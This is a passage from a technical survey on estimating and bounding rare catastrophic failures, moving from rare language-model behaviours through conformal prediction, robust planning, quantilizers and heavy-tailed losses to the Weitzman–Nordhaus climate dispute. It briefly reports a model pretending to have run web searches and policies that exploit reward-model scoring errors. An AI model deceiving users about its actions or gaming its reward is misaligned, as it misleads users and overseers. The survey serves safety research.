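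Searches for a rare event can also fail to find it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied small models and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest events, importance sampling over possible inputs often found no input that triggered the event, so it estimated the probability as zero. The paper's method works through a series of less extreme events that lead up to the rare one. It samples internal activations from a fitted distribution, so its accuracy depends on the fit. In the paper's tests, this method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better.

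Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a similar series of steps in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, and need no access to a model's internals. They start with random prompts, keep the fraction whose answers are most extreme, generate variations of those, and repeat. If they keep 10% three times, and 20% of the final set exceeds the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give extremely long answers. But their prompts are strings of tokens built from random numbers, and building them differently gives substantially different probabilities. They advise against reading the results as rates in real use.

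### Extrapolating from near misses

A record with no failures may still show how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this by the probability p that a given request produces the bad behaviour. This probability can be small but positive even if the behaviour never appears in testing. They then forecast the largest p among a much larger number of requests.

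Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln p for the most dangerous request often falls as a power of the number of requests. Suppose one request in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Going from 100 requests to 1,000 then multiplies −ln p for the worst request by 2/3, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a p of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this power law to the ten highest values in the test.

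The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When it used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the data gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

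Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because measuring it takes little compute. Angell and colleagues instead used their estimate of the probability of harmful answers in general. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. In both studies, the requests used to make the forecasts came from the same source as those used to check them. Jones and colleagues leave open how accurate the forecasts remain when users change their behaviour.

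Extrapolation needs a measurement that rises as a failure approaches. The machine's record contains only the word "running", but an engineer who had logged a bearing's temperature could estimate how often it would reach the temperature at which it seizes. That estimate would limit the probability of an accident caused by a seized bearing, but not of one caused by a voltage spike, which the bearing's temperature would not predict.

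### Failures that a simulator cannot produce

Searching can find only failures that the test environment can produce, and even a realistic environment can miss some. To predict how often a new model would misbehave, Williams and colleagues had it write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

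They trace most of that error to differences between the test system and the real one. When they compared simulations based on old conversations with simulations based on new ones, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could therefore remove much of the error for behaviours that already occur. It would not help with a failure that requires a tool the earlier model never had, because the new model would have no chance to use that tool in the old conversations.

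Sample size also limits which failures a simulation is likely to reveal. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest again using importance sampling, by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have now driven far enough for us to compare these calculations with a real record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to fatal crashes. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet did no worse would take 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the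 death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers.

Even with no deaths, Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles would put the upper limit on the death rate at 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. One death would raise the limit to about 2.4. The result also depends on whether to count crashes that another driver caused, since the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

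Limiting the probability of less serious harm takes far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same calculation requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles. After 200 million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had about 150 injuries, enough to estimate the rate directly.

These calculations treat every mile as an independent trial with the same risk. Software updates and new cities weaken that assumption, and some catastrophes would break it completely. For example, a faulty update could disable the brakes of every car on the same morning. For that kind of failure, a day of operation is closer to a single trial than a mile is, and 2,000 days without one would limit its probability only to 0.0015 per day, or about one failure every 22 months. Doubling the number of cars would not lower that limit.

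## Whether a limit survives many steps and a change of policy

After 1,000 uneventful steps, an engineer can put an upper limit of about 0.003 per step on the machine's accident probability. But at that rate, a new job of 1,000 steps would have a 95% chance of an accident, so the limit is almost useless for the job as a whole. The limit also applies only to the policy that produced the record, and a planner may prefer a policy that leads to situations the record contains rarely or not at all.

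### How misses accumulate

Prediction sets have the same problem. If each set misses the true outcome with probability 5% and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 steps is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Dependence can lower this figure, to 5% if the misses at every step occur in the same 5% of runs.

An engineer who doesn't know how the misses depend on one another can use the union bound, which limits the probability of at least one miss to the sum of the miss probabilities at each step. Keeping that sum to 5% over 100 steps means limiting the miss probability at each step to 0.05%. At that level, split conformal prediction needs at least 1,999 calibration cases to give a finite set, compared with 19 at a 5% miss probability.

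Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) divide the permitted error this way in *Safety Beyond the Training Data* to control a simulated car and a simulated quadcopter. Their controller plans 15 steps ahead and allows a miss probability of 0.1/15, or 0.67%, at each step, which adds up to 10% for the plan. It then carries out only the first step and plans again. Each new plan adds 0.67% to the bound on the probability of breaking a safety constraint, so the bound reaches 100% after 150 steps. The true probability may be much lower, but the theorem no longer limits it.

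### Calibrating whole runs

The alternative is to give each trajectory a single score. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, predict a trajectory from its starting state and control inputs. They divide the error at each step by its typical size and use the largest result as the trajectory's score. A threshold on the score covers all the steps at once. The errors within a trajectory can depend on one another in any way, as long as the trajectories are independent.

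For α = 0.05, ordinary split conformal prediction would need 19 trajectories. But its guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and an engineer has only one. With 100 calibration trajectories, the sets cover less than 95% of new trajectories in 43.6% of cases. Huang and colleagues therefore use a higher threshold, which gives coverage of at least 1 − α with confidence 1 − δ. Such a threshold exists if

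(1 − α)^n ≤ δ,

which is the rule of three applied to whole trajectories. For α = δ = 0.05, it requires 59 trajectories, however long they are.

Calibrating on whole trajectories instead of single steps saves little data. If each trajectory has 100 steps, 59 trajectories contain 5,900 steps, while calibrating single steps at a miss probability of 0.05%, with the same confidence, takes 5,990. The main advantage is that the engineer no longer has to treat successive steps as exchangeable, which they rarely are. However, each run counts as only one sample. The machine's 1,000 steps amount to one run of a 1,000-step job, and one success shows only that the failure probability is at most 95%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee also covers only the calibrated number of steps, so calibration over 100 steps gives no limit for step 101.

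### Giving unknown transitions an extreme value

To compare policies, a planner needs a bound on value as well as on the probability of a miss. It can bound the value by sending every unknown transition to an absorbing state, which the system can never leave, and giving that state an extreme value.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-MAX* (2002) assigns the best possible value to unknown actions. Its learner treats an action in a given state as unknown until it has tried the action there a set number of times. In the learner's model, every unknown action leads to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward forever. Apart from estimation errors in the known part, a policy's value in this model is therefore an upper bound on its true value. A learner that maximizes this bound either gets nearly the best possible reward or soon tries something unknown and learns from it. This method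 explores efficiently, but it is dangerous if an unknown action could cause a catastrophe.

Kidambi and colleagues' *MOReL* (2020) learned from a fixed set of data. It trained several models and treated an action as unknown wherever their predictions disagreed too much. It gave unknown actions a very low value by sending them to an absorbing state with a penalty, so a policy's value in the model was approximately a lower bound on its true value.

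Suppose that on each step, the machine has a 0.001 chance of entering a state that the engineer has never studied, and that all rewards lie between −100 and 2. With γ = 0.99, the unstudied state is worth between −10,000 and 200. If v is its value,

V = 1 + 0.99·(0.999·V + 0.001·v),

so the machine is worth between −810 and 109.

Neither method would account for the machine's original accident, because "keep running" is the most familiar action in the record. Both would treat that action as known and value the policy at 100. To include the accident, the engineer would have to give even well-known actions some probability of leading to the worst state, as a total variation set does.

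### Bounds from a partly built search tree

Many planners build a tree of possible futures by simulating from the current state. The model may list a million next states, but the tree contains only those the simulations have sampled. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) bounds the effect of the missing branches.

They keep the original probabilities of the sampled branches instead of rescaling them to add up to one. Suppose a run lasts H steps, without discounting, and every reward lies between r_min and r_max. Let V̂ be the expected reward from the part of the run inside the tree, and m the expected number of steps spent there. The run then spends H − m steps outside on average, so

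V̂ + r_min·(H − m) ≤ V ≤ V̂ + r_max·(H − m).

With an uncertainty set, V̂ becomes the lowest expected reward inside the tree over all models in the set. If r_min is negative and r_max is positive, m becomes the smallest expected number of steps inside the tree. The bounds then apply to the policy's lower value. They hold for any uncertainty set, rectangular or not, and sampling error cannot invalidate them. Adding branches can only raise m, so the gap between the bounds narrows as the tree grows.

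For example, suppose the machine's job takes 100 steps and a broken machine loses 100 on every remaining step. The model gives the accident its true probability of 0.0001, but the tree contains only the uneventful branch. A run spends 99.5 steps inside the tree on average and 0.49 outside, so its value is between 50.2 and 100. The true value is 50.2, because the missing branch is as bad as the limits on reward allow.

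The gap widens quickly with the horizon. If a run has a 1% chance of leaving the tree at each step, it spends an average of 0.44 steps outside when H = 10 and 37 when H = 100. As long as few runs leave, this average grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because a longer run has more chances to leave and more steps remaining after it does.

For rectangular sets, Massas and Indelman also compute an upper and a lower bound for each action, working back from the ends of the tree. Their planner explores the action with the highest upper bound and discards any action whose upper bound is below another's lower bound. It stops early if one action's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others.

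The method was tested on Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without slipping into a hole. In all 50 separately grown trees, the exact value of a fixed policy fell within the bounds. A second test compared planners on a 16-by-16 grid with a true slip probability of 5%. The planners used assumed probabilities from 1% to 60%, with uncertainty sets wide enough to contain the true one. Looking 11 steps ahead, the new planner earned nearly the maximum reward up to an assumed probability of 50%, while ordinary tree search and an earlier robust version did much worse. At 60%, the uncertainty set was so wide that the new planner became too cautious.

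The method also works with very large models. As the number of states rose from 100 to over a million, its decision time stayed at 5 to 6 milliseconds, while the earlier robust version's rose from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds.

These results cover outcomes that the search leaves out but whose probabilities still come from the model. In the experiments, the uncertainty sets gave no probability to any outcome that had zero probability under the model. With the machine's fitted model, the tree would include every outcome with positive probability under that model, and both bounds for the 100-step job would be 100. If the uncertainty set allowed an accident probability of up to 0.003 per step, the lower bound would fall to about −1,260.

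### A limit that carries over to a new policy

Suppose an engineer has long experience with one policy and wants to replace it. Let f(h, a) be the expected loss from outcomes that the model omits when the system takes action a after history h. Let d_old(h, a) and d_new(h, a) be the probabilities that the two policies reach that situation. If the new policy reaches every situation at most k times as often as the old one, then

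Σ d_new(h, a)·f(h, a) ≤ k · Σ d_old(h, a)·f(h, a).

The new policy's expected unmodelled loss is therefore at most k times the old policy's. The inequality holds term by term because f is never negative. It also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it.

This bound does not depend on a worst-case value. If the old policy's hidden losses are acceptable on average, the engineer can limit the new policy's losses without knowing what they are. The same argument applies to the probability of an accident. After 1,000 independent runs without an accident, the rule of three limits the old policy's accident probability to 0.3% per run. For a new policy with k = 10, the limit is then 3% per run.

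Suwandi shows that no smaller k works for every possible loss. All the loss might occur in the one situation where the ratio between the two policies is largest, and the bound would then be exact.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) limits this ratio through the choice of action. A quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

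Suppose operators use 1,000 plans equally often, and the plan that looks best in the model has a hidden flaw that causes a loss of 1,000,000. Choosing a plan at random has an expected hidden loss of 1,000, while always taking the best-looking plan has a hidden loss of 1,000,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 plans, so its expected hidden loss is 10,000.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A rule that meets the guarantee for every possible cost cannot multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q, because all the cost might come from that action. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within this limit by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

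The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it is weak if the operators already take large hidden risks. It also weakens over repeated decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that makes 20 choices can make a particular sequence of actions 2^20 (about a million) times as probable as it is under the base distribution. Applying the rule once to complete plans keeps the factor at 2, but the base distribution must then contain good complete plans.

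### Where the ratio fails

If the old policy never took an action that the new one takes, no finite k exists. In one of Suwandi's examples, the data contain only a safe action, which succeeds half the time. The model predicts that action's results perfectly, but it gives an untried action a 10% chance of success when the true chance is 90%. The planner never tries the better action, so the error doesn't appear in the data. If the model predicted 90% and the true chance were 10%, the planner would choose the untried action and do much worse than expected.

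Even when every action appears in the data, k can grow exponentially with the horizon. Suwandi considers a system that chooses at random between two actions, L times. The model is right about every sequence except the one that repeats the first action throughout. That sequence has a 1/4 chance of a reward, but the model predicts 3/4. All the others have a 1/2 chance, so the planner picks the one the model gets wrong. With L = 20, this sequence appears about once in a million training runs, so k is about a million. The error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the model's divergence from the truth.

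The ratio is much smaller if hidden losses depend only on the current state and action. Suppose operators switch a machine on or off at random at every step, and a new policy keeps it on for 100 steps. An unbroken run of that length becomes about 10^30 times as probable, but the machine is only about twice as likely to be running at any one step. Using k = 2 is therefore correct if accidents depend only on whether the machine is running, but far too low if continuous running overheats a bearing. Suwandi's theorems use complete histories, and the paper warns against replacing them with a compressed description.

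Two kinds of rarity can also multiply. Suppose that 1% of the machines in the data have a worn bearing and that operators used an emergency setting in 1% of runs, regardless of wear. A policy that always uses the setting on a worn machine relies on a combination found in one run in 10,000. Suwandi proves that the two factors multiply fully once the history identifies the type of machine. Before then, the model makes the same prediction for both types, and only the rarity of the setting matters.

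A low average divergence can hide errors after a rare event for a similar reason. Suppose a warning light comes on in one run in 1,000, and the model's predictions are perfect except after the light comes on. Its average divergence over all runs is then only a thousandth of its divergence in the runs with the light. The average therefore gives an engineer very little assurance about predictions made after the light comes on, when they matter most.

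The exact form of Suwandi's bound on value error uses a cutoff c for the ratio. Let p be the probability that the new policy enters a situation where the ratio exceeds c, and η the model's divergence on the training data, in bits. For returns between 0 and 1, the error in the policy's value is at most

p + √(0.347·c·η).

With p = 0.01, c = 10 and η = 0.0001, this is about 0.029. If returns instead span a range of 100,000, the possible error is about 2,900. Unlike the bound with a finite k, this one depends on a limit on how bad outcomes can be.

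### Calibrated world models that control robots

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) calibrates a learned model for use in a controller. The model compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. Seo and Bajcsy put a Kullback–Leibler uncertainty set around each prediction and exclude states that look unlike the training data. To choose the set's radius, they score each calibration trajectory by its largest divergence. A safety filter then overrides any action that could lead to failure under the worst prediction in the set.

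They first tested the filter on a simulated car that must avoid a circular obstacle. In one version, a disturbance randomly reverses the steering, and in the other, it pushes the car off course. They trained the model on 4,000 trajectories and calibrated the set on 1,000 more, with a target miss rate of 1%. Since they knew the true dynamics, they could calculate which states were unsafe. A state is unsafe if the worst disturbance would cause a collision despite the best steering. In the table, "false-safe" is the share of unsafe states that the filter judged safe, and "false alarm" is the share of safe states that it judged unsafe.

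| Uncertainty set | False-safe, reversed steering | False alarm, reversed steering | False-safe, pushed off course | False alarm, pushed off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average prediction) | 13.0% | 0.6% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Half the calibrated radius | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated radius | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
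| Calibrated radius, unfamiliar states allowed | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 75.9% |

Calibration helps to balance the two kinds of error. But even at the calibrated radius, the filter classified 4.6% or 6.6% of unsafe states as safe. The 1% target limits how often a trajectory contains a transition outside the set, not the share of states that the filter misclassifies. The filter also relies on neural networks to search for the worst case, and they may not find it.

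The method also worked on harder tasks. In a simulation where a robot arm had to slide one block onto another, the filter reduced one control policy's failure rate from 54% to 19% and raised its success rate from 44% to 73%. When the filter allowed unfamiliar states, the filter intervened too readily and the success rate fell to zero. On a real arm that had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

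The check for unfamiliar states stops the filter from predicting absurd failures, but it would also exclude a real catastrophe if the data contained nothing like it. The block-task experiment did not test this case, because its training data included failures as well as successes.

The guarantee also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration trajectories, but a filter or a new controller changes what the robot does. Huang and colleagues point out that controllers designed for high performance often work at the limits of their inputs, which pushes the system towards states that are rare in the data. They therefore calibrate the prediction error instead of the states. In a linear system with random noise, this error depends on the controller only through mistakes in the model. When they changed the controller and the starting states, average coverage stayed above 99%, while sets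 calibrated directly on the states lost coverage. This approach requires the noise to be the same under both controllers, so it would fail if, for example, running a machine faster made a sudden breakdown more likely.

Srinivasan and colleagues give more weight to calibration cases close to the current situation. Their guarantee subtracts a term for the remaining differences, which they bound by assuming the distribution of model errors changes gradually from place to place. In one test, a car had to cross an area missing from the training data, where the steering and acceleration behaved differently. In ten runs, an uncalibrated controller failed twice, one using sets of a fixed shape failed once, and theirs never failed. With a quadcopter, their method succeeded in eight of ten runs and the uncalibrated controller in four. Ten runs without a failure are consistent with a failure probability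 of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The assumption of gradual change would be wrong at the edge of a cliff or a patch of ice.

Changes in the surroundings can break a guarantee even if the policy stays the same. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider a vehicle among pedestrians and other cars that may behave differently as traffic density or visibility changes. They use a learned model to generate calibration data for the current conditions, then enlarge the prediction sets to allow for a limited difference between generated and real behaviour. If that difference is at most r in total variation distance, the probability that a set misses the real behaviour can be at most r higher than for generated behaviour. To keep this probability to at most 5% with r = 3%, an engineer would calibrate the sets to a 2% miss probability on the generated data. But r has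 to come from an assumption or other data, and the whole 3% could consist of crashes.

### Loss in the remaining δ

The method of Huang and colleagues limits the share of new runs that leave their sets to α, and this guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. Here δ is the chance that the calibration data were misleading and the true share is larger than α. Suppose 1,000 robots each do one run using the same calibrated sets, with α = δ = 0.05. If the calibration is sound, at most about 50 of them should leave their sets. But there is up to a 5% chance that the sets are too small, and all 1,000 robots would then share that fault.

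Neither number limits the loss when something goes wrong. Suppose a run stays inside its sets with probability 95% and is worth at least 90 when it does. The expected value could then be as low as −415 under the earlier bound from a cap and a worst value if the worst possible run is worth −10,000, and −4,915 if it is worth −100,000.

Many of these guarantees also stop holding the first time a transition falls outside its set. The system may then be in a state that the model has never represented, and the sets for later steps start from the wrong state. The error could be a small deviation from which the controller recovers, or it could start a chain of failures that lasts for the rest of the run.

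## Whether there is a worst value

Raising the worst possible loss from 10,000 to 100,000 lowered the bound in the last example from −415 to −4,915. Every finite lower bound so far has needed a worst possible value, including those from the robust learning methods that assume a lowest value of zero. A theorem from 1956 shows that it is impossible to estimate this value from data without further assumptions.

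### Why a sample cannot bound a mean

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no finite sample gives an informative confidence interval for a mean if the tails of the distribution can be anything. The reason is that any distribution can be changed so that, with a small probability ε, the outcome is replaced by a loss of M/ε. This lowers the mean by about ε × M/ε = M, but n independent observations contain none of these losses with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is close to 1 when ε is much smaller than 1/n.

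For example, an accident with a probability of 0.0001 per step and a loss of 100,000 gives the machine a value of −881. An accident with a probability of one in a billion per step and a loss of 10 billion gives it almost the same value, −890. But in the second case, a million steps would pass without an accident 99.9% of the time.

Suppose a method calculates a lower limit B on the mean from n observations, and B is correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution. B must then be correct at least 95% of the time for the altered distribution, whose mean is lower by about M. The two distributions produce the same records except with probability about nε, so B must be equally low for nearly 95% of the original distribution's records. Because ε can be arbitrarily small and M arbitrarily large, B must be minus infinity at least 95% of the time.

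Angelopoulos and colleagues state the theorem for intervals. If outcomes have no limit in either direction, a valid 95% interval for the mean must contain any given number at least 95% of the time, whatever the true mean is. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, shows that the result also holds when the data collected so far determine when sampling stops. An engineer therefore can't avoid it by collecting data until the average seems to settle.

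For any one distribution with a finite variance, the textbook interval (the sample mean plus or minus about two standard errors) approaches its stated coverage as the record grows. But the length of record it needs depends on the distribution, which the engineer doesn't know. After 1,000 runs with identical results, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

### Assumptions that restore a bound

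The simplest remedy is a known range. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) explains that the theorem no longer applies if every outcome lies between two known numbers, a and b. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower limit on the mean of

sample mean − (b − a)·√(ln(1/α)/(2n)),

which is correct with probability at least 1 − α. This can be very cautious, because it allows for the most variable distribution in the range. An empirical Bernstein interval uses the sample variance as well, but keeps a term for losses that the sample may have missed.

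The table shows how far each lower limit falls below the sample mean after 1,000 identical runs, at 95% confidence, if the worst possible run is 100,000 below the usual one. The rule of three assumes that the engineer chose "anything worse than usual" as the event before the runs.

| Method | Allowance for unseen losses |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | about 3,870 |
| Empirical Bernstein | about 860 |
| Rule of three | about 300 |

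All three allowances are proportional to the range, so a finite but enormous worst value is little better than having no worst value. With a range of a billion, even the smallest allowance is about three million.

A lower limit on the mean requires a worst value but no best value. The engineer can cap every reward at some chosen level, which can only lower the mean, and then apply any method for bounded outcomes. In *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, Van Parys and Zwart (2025) study rewards that are never negative but occasionally huge. Subtracting a fixed margin from the sample mean is not very safe here, because the chance of overestimating the true mean falls only as a power of the sample size. They instead take the lowest mean among distributions within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of the data. They prove that, in large samples, no other estimator with the same protection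 against overestimates is less cautious. If losses can also be huge, they say, the problem needs at least an assumption such as a finite moment of order greater than 1.

A known limit on a moment, which is the average of a power of the outcome, can replace the worst value. In the construction above, the hidden loss adds ε·(M/ε)² = M²/ε to the average squared outcome. If that average cannot exceed v, then M is at most √(v·ε). An event that 1,000 observations could plausibly miss has an ε of at most about 0.003, so the hidden loss is at most about √(0.003·v). For the machine with L = 100,000, the accident contributes 1,000,000 to the average squared loss per step. An engineer who knew this could conclude that the hidden loss is at most about 55 per step, while the true figure is 10.

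The moment limit has to be known in advance. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) stresses that estimating a mean is provably impossible without one. The limit cannot be worked out from a sample, because, as Chen notes, the variance is as impossible to bound from data as the mean. An engineer who assumes a moment limit is therefore making a claim about rare losses that needs its own justification, and this claim is usually harder to explain than a worst value.

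### Small distances between models

If there is no worst value, a model can be close to the truth in total variation distance and still overestimate a policy's value by any amount. A set of radius 0.003 around the model allows a probability of 0.003 to move to an arbitrarily large loss, so the policy's expected value has no finite lower bound over that set.

Kullback–Leibler sets are more restrictive because they limit how much a distribution can raise the probability of extreme losses. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, propose measuring the risk of a wrong model by the largest expected loss over such a set. For a loss X under a model P, the largest expected loss over all Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ r is

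the minimum over t > 0 of (r + ln E_P[e^(tX)]) / t.

The largest expected loss is finite if the average of e^(tX), called an exponential moment, is finite for some positive t. Otherwise, the largest expected loss is infinite for every positive r. The infinite case occurs when the loss is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a loss above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

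Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this by construction. They choose a high threshold t, raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, and scale down everything else. The expected loss rises by at least about c, because the losses above the threshold are all larger than t. The divergence is roughly

(c/t)·ln(1/P(X > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as the threshold rises.

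Suppose the probability of a loss above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so the average loss is 1.5. The table shows what happens when a new distribution raises the probability of the largest losses.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence | Rise in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | about 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | about 15 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | about 1,500 |

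By contrast, suppose the probability of a loss above x is e^(−x), so the average loss is 1. Over a KL set of radius 0.003, the expected loss can rise only to about 1.08.

Reducing the radius doesn't solve the problem. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) prove in *What's in a ball?* that a small set allows the same types of tail as a large one. Around a lognormal model, a standard choice for insurance losses, every KL set, however small, contains distributions with no finite mean. Polynomial divergences keep the worst case finite but rule out any tail of a heavier type than the lognormal. Kruse and colleagues therefore design divergences that allow heavier tails up to a limit the user sets, and apply them to the severity of solar flares that threaten spacecraft. The user's limit works much like a moment condition, so this method also needs prior knowledge of the tail.

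A KL set around a fitted model with a finite list of losses always gives a finite worst value, but only because the set excludes every model that gives probability to a loss missing from the list.

Kwa and colleagues are mainly interested in language models. Developers often train these to maximize a score from a learned reward model, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original language model. The penalty is meant to stop the new model from exploiting errors in the score. But if scores under the original model are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. If true usefulness is light-tailed, that policy is hardly more useful than the original model. Here the extreme outcomes are inflated scores instead of losses, but the mathematics is the same.

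In their tests, two open reward models appeared to be light-tailed, although one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those models, but the search did not cover all possible texts. Their guarantee of good outcomes also requires the score's errors to be independent of usefulness, which a light tail does not prove.

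### The dispute over infinite expected loss

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considers a society that has to learn the spread of a distribution from limited data. Let C be future consumption, net of climate damage, as a fraction of today's, and let Y = ln C. In the simplest version, Y is normally distributed with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation.

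After n observations, averaging over the possible standard deviations with Bayes' rule gives a Student t-distribution as the prediction for Y. It looks almost normal in the middle, but its tails fall only as a power of Y. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. The expected value of an extra unit is therefore the exponential moment again, with −Y as the loss. It is infinite because, as Y falls, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power.

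More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes it thin enough. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" extends this result well beyond the normal distribution. It implies that a society would make almost any sacrifice today to secure a little consumption in the worst futures.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the result needs two strong assumptions, one of which is that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a utility function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much, which suggests that ruin is extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

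The other assumption is a very fat tail. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, and utility is proportional to −c^(1−a), where a is the aversion to risk. Expected utility is finite when a is less than k + 2. With k = 1.5 and a = 2.5 it is finite, and with k = 1 and a = 3.5 it is not. Weitzman's result is more extreme because he gives the fat tail to the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total ruin far more probable than any power of c would. The disagreement is therefore partly about which quantity has the fat tail, and a finite sample gives little evidence about that.

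Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail of the distribution followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2, which makes it too thin to produce an infinite expected loss at ordinary levels of risk aversion. For falls of more than 70%, the estimated exponent was only about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. These data are useful evidence about national disasters but much weaker evidence about a global collapse, because they do not include one.

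Nordhaus also uses ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. In his paper, Weitzman anticipates a limit of this kind and answers that nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do. In the published version of the reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus finds no universal rule for when cost–benefit analysis applies. In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) says he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a model of the climate and the economy. Its welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails, but the discount rate still mattered under some plausible assumptions.

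Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. But replacing it with a finite number requires another assumption, and the answer can depend heavily on which one is chosen.

### A cap based on the value of a life

Weitzman's own remedy is to set a lowest level of consumption, D, at which society in effect dies. To choose D, he adapts the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the money people accept for small risks of death. Let λ be the extra consumption, as a multiple of current consumption, that a society would require per unit of added risk of its own end. If λ is 100, for example, the society would accept an added risk of 0.01% in return for 1% more consumption.

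With η = 2, the formula for the lowest level is D = 1/(1 + λ). The largest share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of ruin is then

q·λ / (1 + q·λ).

The table applies this to a 0.5% probability of ruin. The 83% figure is Weitzman's own example.

| λ | Lowest consumption, as a share of today's | Share worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
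| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Estimates for individual lives suggest a λ of about 100. Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher for civilization, or for life on Earth, and hopes to estimate it only to within a factor of ten. A tenfold difference in λ is the difference between giving up a third of all consumption and giving up most of it.

For any fixed λ, enough data would bring the answer close to the truth, but for any fixed amount of data, a large enough λ almost entirely determines the answer. Weitzman acknowledges this and argues that the only legitimate way to avoid it is to have strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited.

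### Setting a worst value in practice

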